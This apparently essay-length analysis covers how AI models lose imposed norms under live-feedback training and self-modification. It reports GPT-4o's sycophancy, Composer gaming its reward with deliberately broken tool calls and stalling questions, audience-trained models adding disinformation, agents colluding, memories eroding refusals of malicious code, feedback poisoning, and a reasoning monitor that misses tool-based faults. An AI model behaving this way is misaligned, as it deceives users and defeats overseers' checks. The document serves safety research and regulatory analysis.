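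An example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the thumbs get a reward weight of σ, the main signal gets the rest, and two replies to a bad business plan score as follows:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs | Combined, σ = 0.2 | Combined, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The main signal scores the frank reply higher at every setting, but above σ = 1/3 training rewards flattery more. OpenAI has not published the weights it used. It calls its explanation an early assessment and did not report tests that separate the effect of the thumbs feedback from that of the other changes.

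*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live experiment on another chat service that did vary the weight. The researchers trained a model to get "Love" reactions, which users could attach to its messages. They compared no weight, a moderate weight and an aggressive one, and each version answered at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is better evidence that the weight itself matters than OpenAI's account is, although ending a conversation too early is much less serious than encouraging someone's anger.

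OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The update generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

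By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

- to let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the numbers look good;
- to add tests for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests;
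- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first;
- to emphasise users' long-term satisfaction in its training;
- to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first of these is the most relevant to imposed norms because it makes compliance a condition of release rather than one more score to add. Long-term satisfaction is still user feedback, so it would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with bad advice they remain grateful for. OpenAI also planned more personalisation, which could make flattery easier to avoid but would give a model more ways to distinguish one user from another.

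### Models trained to win an audience

A developer can also state the norm in the model's instructions while training the model on audience reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They had instructions to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article.

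For each task, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments. The audience's choice was the only reward, and it included no check on whether the message was true.

With text feedback, the models won more often against their untrained versions in every task. The winning margins, in percentage points above an even split, were 0.5 in sales, 3.0 in elections and 7.5 on social media for Qwen, and 5.9, 4.9 and 2.4 for Llama. The next table gives the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected each kind of problem before and after that training:

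| Task and problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections, populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media, disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media, encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers and invented fewer figures.

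The headline numbers are easy to misread. The reported 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is a relative increase, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation, but these results come from different models trained by different methods. The gain in votes was Llama's, while the rise in disinformation came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points in votes.

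Some increases are also too small to be certain. In three repeated checks, GPT-4o flagged between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of the untrained Llama's sales pitches, and between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent of the trained model's. GPT-4o counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, and phrases such as "take back" as populism, which many people would not consider a violation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on what the audience rewards.

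In the experiment, an instruction to be truthful did not reliably hold the rates steady while training rewarded something else. The experiment doesn't show how much the instruction helped, because every model received such an instruction. El and Zou suggest using automatic checks during training to suppress violations, but warn that no single check will catch every kind. As the booking filter shows, training can shift a model from a violation that the check detects to one that it misses.

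A company that provides training can also refuse certain uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks. Such a refusal blocks a whole subject, whether or not the messages are honest, and leaves the allowed tasks without that protection.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on live users much more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts, −0.25 if they reject, and 0 if the model offers nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns an average of

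0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should offer it only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same amount of work, that means about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from removing suggestions that people would have rejected.

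In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Collect users' interactions with the current version.
2. Convert their reactions into rewards, and use these to adjust the model.
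3. Run the new version through a set of tests to look for signs that it has become worse.
4. Release it if the results are good.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3 per cent faster. The account gives no margins of error for these modest gains, and none of the three measures counts norm violations.

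In training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example where the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it would solve a task 30 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

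In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise excessive ones, so the share of replies containing edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

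### Whether real users expose violations

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. Each exploit therefore becomes "a bug report" that helps the company repair the reward.

Programming suits this argument well. Code often fails visibly, the person who asked for it usually suffers from the failure, and keeping an edit is stronger evidence of approval than a thumbs up. But in the one case where the account explains how Cursor found an exploit, Cursor's own monitoring caught it. The number of edits was useful because it was separate from the reward that had encouraged the questions.

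The GPT-4o case also supports part of the argument. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour, including users' feedback, to withdraw the update. But users had already tried it in the A/B test, and their reactions were one of the reasons OpenAI released it. Real users can therefore expose a violation or reward it, depending on which reactions a company collects and how it interprets them.

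The 2 per cent result is harder to answer, because the exploited users are satisfied. In the earlier example, targeting them raised the average rating from 7.94 to 8.02. The new version would pass a release check for falling satisfaction, and the other 98 per cent of users would have nothing to report. Cursor's plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations could make such problems more likely, since fewer people would see each version's behaviour.

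Users may also be unable to see a violation, as with the failed bookings, or may not be the people it harms. If Composer wrote code that worked but exposed customers' data, the programmer might keep it, and Composer would be rewarded for it. Jackson and colleagues make their argument on the condition that the reward captures what users want, but an imposed norm often protects people other than the user.

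El and Zou suggest that real audiences might punish invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. Their test with people doesn't settle this, because participants said only which product description would make them more likely to buy, and the researchers did not test whether they noticed false claims. Participants chose the trained Llama's descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, but only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than the reported significance test indicates.

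Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts can cause a model to give other users false information. A company that treats every reaction as a sincere report of quality would train on this malicious feedback.

A more direct check is to test each new version with the cues that might trigger targeting, such as the stored notes of users who seem dependent on the chatbot. In the discussion below their online post, the researchers thought such tests could be cheap enough to run regularly on every user's notes. They expected the tests to catch some, but probably not all, of the harmful behaviour.

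## Keeping norms in force as agents change after release

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, but some agents also change between releases. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. Many agents can save notes, edit their own standing instructions and write new tools, so an agent that passed its tests in January may behave differently in March, even if its developer has released nothing in between.

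Suppose a family's assistant must not give medical details to anyone who doesn't need them. It leaves a child's medicines off a form for a school trip, and a parent complains that the form is incomplete. The complaint is fair, and four parts of the assistant can change in response:

- The weights, the numbers inside the model, change if the developer retrains it on the complaint. Fuller answers then become more likely for all sorts of requests.
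- The memory, which holds records of past tasks, gains the corrected form as an example of success.
- The instructions gain a line such as "always include full health details".
- The tools gain a small program that copies the child's health record into any form.

Each change improves the next school form. But if a football club later asks for an emergency contact, each could also lead the assistant to send the club a list of medicines. The test at release can't rule this out, because its result applies only to the combination of weights, memory, instructions and tools that the developer tested.

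### Rewards for breaking a rule

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested how well models trained to follow rules keep following them when breaking them brings a greater reward. They invented 16 situations, such as a baker who must buy flour only from Store A although Store B is cheaper. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to follow the rules using two common methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

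Each model then made choices in 64 new scenarios over six rounds. The prompt in each round listed the model's earlier choices and their rewards, so its memory changed but its weights did not. The table gives the percentage of choices that broke the rule:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 42.2 | 46.9 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
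| Qwen, GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama, no extra training | 50.0 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama, DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama, GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 20.3 |

A developer who tested the GRPO-trained Llama only in round 1 would have counted 5 violations in 64 scenarios, but by round 6 there were 13. The training still helped, since each trained model broke fewer rules in every round than the same model without it. Most of the increases were gradual, not the sudden switch that the word "tipping" suggests. The clearest exception was Qwen with GRPO, whose violation rate rose 17 points after a single round.

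Han and colleagues built the test so that breaking the rule always earned more, to imitate a lapse in supervision. They kept the rules ethically neutral, so going to Store B harmed nobody. The results show that a few rewarded violations can weaken a trained preference, but not how often real work rewards violations or whether a model would give up a rule against serious harm as easily. The experiment had no comparison in which both choices earned the same, so some of the increase in violations may have come from models repeating their earlier choices.

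A mathematics test favoured the shortcut of reasoning without a tool, which carried a penalty of 1 unit, compared with 3 for using the tool. As the Qwen models solved more easy problems, their tool use fell from 8 per cent to between 0 and 2 per cent. The GRPO-trained model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 83 to 92 per cent, then fell to 54. Since the models seldom used the tool even at the start, giving it up probably explains little of the drop in accuracy.

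Violations can also spread between agents that observe one another. Han and colleagues put eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a game where each chose whether to collude. If enough colluded, all eight multiplied their capital by 1.2; otherwise, the colluders lost a fifth of their capital and the others kept theirs. When success required four colluders, 76.8 per cent of agents without extra training colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1 per cent after DPO and 35.7 per cent after GRPO. Collusion then increased over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures usually discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

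With a threshold of four, a single success led all the GRPO-trained agents to collude in the next round. Success rewarded every agent, so those that had not colluded gained nothing by joining if the others colluded again. They may therefore have been copying the majority more than pursuing reward. "Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, since in the example that Han and colleagues trace in detail, the agents share information and everyone benefits.

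### Safety before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safely agents behaved before and after they changed. Every model that had learned by setting and solving its own coding problems became less safe on standard tests with harmful requests. They also found that this kind of decline can occur without explicitly harmful training data. Safety declined gradually in two runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

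Some of these were base models, which lack the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so their decline is weaker evidence about finished products. But an agent that had learned to operate a computer also got worse. After self-training, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

Adding memory caused a large drop in refusals without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems over three rounds and saved a summary of its strategies. Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4 per cent of them without the saved strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. Instructing the model to treat memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. However, the comparison was with no memory at all,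 so any long passage of programming advice might have had the same effect as the strategies.

Researchers ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. This is only one run with a small test, but it suggests that a single rewarded violation can be enough to cause such a collapse.

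For a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, preparing 40 cases in which a shortcut had previously earned good feedback but would now harm the user or the company. Seven models took the harmful shortcut in about 72 per cent of cases on average, and never without the memories. As in the baker's case, the researchers had built the reward for bad behaviour into the setting.

The way an agent combines its answers can weaken a norm. Shao and colleagues let a program improve the workflow of a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, and the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated three answers and selected one, sometimes choosing a harmful answer because it was more detailed. If each answer had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time. Answers to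 the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how combining answers can make an agent less safe even if each answer is as safe as before.

The researchers also tested eight models that wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on the second task. The researchers did not compare them with agents that could not save tools, so the test can't show how much of the problem came from saving tools.

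### Pairing a changing agent with a fixed one

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison by pairing each changing agent with one that used the same model but could not change. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, all much more recent than those in the earlier studies. The agents worked as assistants to a fictional person with linked emails, calendars, and bank and health records.

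There were 48 sequences of tasks, each designed to test one kind of harm after changes to one part of the agent. A sequence worked as follows:

1. The agent attempts five ordinary tasks and receives feedback on whether it has completed them.
2. After the feedback, it can change either its instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the sequence.
3. The researchers switch off further changes and give both agents five safety tests, all of which they can complete without a violation.
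4. If only the changed agent commits a violation, another language model judges whether one of the saved changes caused it.

The agents never received feedback on safety, like a learner that keeps receiving reward after release but no reports of violations. The ordinary tasks encouraged them to be faster, more complete or more consistent, much as the parent's complaint did, and none included an instruction to commit a violation. This makes the benchmark more realistic than a game in which every violation earns more reward.

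The changed agents completed 47.2 per cent of the 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the fixed agents. They also committed violations in 316 tests, while the fixed agents committed none. This difference is partly due to how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with tests that a fixed agent passed, then had a program rewrite them up to five times to find versions that only the changed agent failed. The result therefore shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

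The results for all the versions that the program tried are more informative. Each agent attempted 3,435 of them:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Both agents committed a violation | 591 |
| Only the changed agent did | 514 |
| Only the fixed agent did | 242 |
| Neither did | 2,088 |

The changed agents committed violations in 32 per cent of attempts and the fixed agents in 24 per cent. Only the changed agent committed a violation in 514 cases, and only the fixed agent did in 242. An agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task, so some of the 514 violations would probably have occurred without any saved changes, and the 242 give a rough idea of how many. The difference, 272, is about 8 per cent of all attempts, and it comes from tasks that a program was rewriting to expose failures. The reported significance tests also treat several versions of one task as separate evidence,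 which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Changes to tools led to violations in 55.8 per cent of the final tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for changes to instructions and 37.1 per cent for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default. In the instructions, new rules containing words such as "always" often took priority over the safety rules at the top. The comparison links a violation to the agent's changes as a whole. Das and colleagues acknowledge that tracing it to one tool or rule would require testing an agent that differed only in that tool or rule.

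### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning to predict whether its output will be harmful. It follows each risk, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, from where it enters the reasoning to see whether the agent corrects it. Two small classifiers flag suspicious patterns, and GPT 5.6 Sol then checks whether the risk is still likely to cause harm. In Kimi's reasoning, the fixed agents left 27.8 per cent of these risks uncorrected and the changed agents left 46.6 per cent.

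On 192 examples it was not trained on, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, or 71 per cent, and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent after changes to tools. The fault can be in a tool's code, so the agent's reasoning looks harmless when it decides to use the tool.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test, where about 41 per cent of outputs were harmful. If only one output in 100 were harmful, then in every 10,000 outputs the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 960 safe ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A developer could still use the monitor to trigger a second automatic check, but few companies could afford to have a person investigate every alarm. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning,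 which Grok's developer encrypts.

### Testing each update

In their checklist for deployed agents, Shao and colleagues recommend safety-testing every change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect. Such tests catch large, familiar failures. With 160 test requests, a drop in the refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent would be obvious, but a drop from 99 to 98 per cent would be hard to detect, because the expected number of failures would rise only from 1.6 to 3.2. The tests also miss situations that nobody thought to include, such as the football club's request. If an agent proposes changes every day and keeps those that pass, it will accumulate some that passed by luck.

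The developer also has to decide which version to compare the results with. If each day's refusal rate for harmful requests may be up to half a percentage point below the previous day's, the rate could fall from 99 to 69 per cent in 60 days without any version failing. Comparing each version with an unchanged copy of the one people approved exposes this drift. It also helps separate changes in the agent from changes in its tasks. If both the current agent and the unchanged copy start committing more violations, the tasks have probably become harder.

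Comparing an updated agent with a fixed one doesn't reveal violations that both commit, as they did in 591 of the SEABench attempts. The fixed agent can also be following an outdated norm. If the family decides that the football coach should know about the child's asthma, the fixed assistant will keep withholding that information, and the comparison will make the updated assistant look worse for sharing it.

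### Limiting changes and undoing them

A developer can prevent some failures by locking parts of the agent. Locking the weights keeps retraining from eroding the norms, but the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 points while its weights stayed the same. In SEABench, the agents could change only one part at a time, and changes to each part led to violations. Locking the safety instructions is also not enough if the agent can add a rule that overrides them in practice.

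A limit outside the agent is harder to weaken. If the family's email program blocks health records from being sent to unapproved addresses, and the assistant cannot edit that program, nothing in the assistant's notes or tools can remove the block. But the block covers only the cases in its rule, so the assistant could still describe the child's illness in its own words. Strict limits also prevent useful learning, which was the reason for letting the agent change.

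Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, can stop violations from continuing but does not detect them. Restoring the customer service agent's memory from round 50 would remove the lesson about refunds, along with anything useful it had learned since. When change is gradual, there may be no obvious version to restore. The developer needs saved copies of the memory, instructions and tools as well as the weights, and these may differ for every user. That makes rollback harder than it was for OpenAI's GPT-4o update, when one earlier model could replace the new one for everyone. Rollback also cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email, and the restored agent may learn the same lesson again if it keeps getting the same feedback.

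### Consulting the people who set the norm

Tests and comparisons rely on somebody's earlier idea of the norm. The parents could revise that idea by reviewing a sample of the assistant's messages each month. They might notice violations that no test covers, or decide that the child is now old enough to handle medical questions alone. But they can't judge messages outside the sample, and they are unlikely to read the code of a new tool.

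Asking parents to approve each change to the assistant's rules would have limits. A parent who has just complained about an incomplete form may find "Always include full health details" sensible. The parent could judge the rule better after seeing what the assistant would send to the school, the football club and a neighbour under it. Few parents would do this every day, so the system would have to choose which changes to show them.

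Shao and colleagues recommend human review whenever an agent tries to change its basic goals or safety constraints. This keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it could miss changes like those in SEABench, which agents made while trying to do ordinary tasks better. None of the three studies tested whether regular feedback from the people who set a norm would keep it from eroding.

### The European Union's AI Act

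The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and medical devices. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and retrains every night on recruiters' decisions. If the tool ranks older applicants low, recruiters will interview fewer of them. The next night's data will then include fewer older applicants who were hired, and the tool may rank them lower still.

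Article 15 of the Act covers such feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must design it to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. The provider must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The hiring company might ask recruiters to review some randomly chosen applicants regardless of rank, and compare results across age groups. The article allows daily updates and, unlike the settlement over housing advertisements, sets no numerical limit on bias. Because it concerns biased outputs, it does not clearly cover every way reward can erode a norm.

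Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a system is substantially modified. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time.

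The hiring company could not list every night's new weights in advance, but it could describe the range of permitted changes. The plan might let the tool use specified data to adjust the importance of listed qualifications, as long as its accuracy and the differences between age groups stay within stated limits. The company would then need to test each version against those limits to know whether the exception still applied. Adding an analysis of applicants' voices would fall outside the plan, and would require a new assessment if it might affect compliance or if it altered the tool's purpose.

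An agent that writes its own tools is harder to fit into this exception, because the provider can't describe tools that don't exist yet. The provider could specify what kinds of tools the agent may write and what tests they must pass, but it is unclear from the wording of Article 43 whether that would be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring tool, and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

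### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can obtain authorisation for future changes at the same time as for the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
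- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the protocol. The guidance itself is not binding, but a change outside the authorised plan may need a new submission.

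The plan could allow automatic updates to software that detects strokes on brain scans and retrains every night on radiologists' corrections. It would have to describe what retraining may change, keep the software within its intended use and set a standard that each new version must meet. If a version failed, the manufacturer would keep the previous one. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general permission to keep improving the software would not be suitable.

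The nightly test would also need diagnoses made independently of the software. If tired radiologists tended to accept its suggestions, their corrections would leave many of its mistakes in the data. A version trained and tested on those corrections could meet the standard every night while still missing the same strokes.
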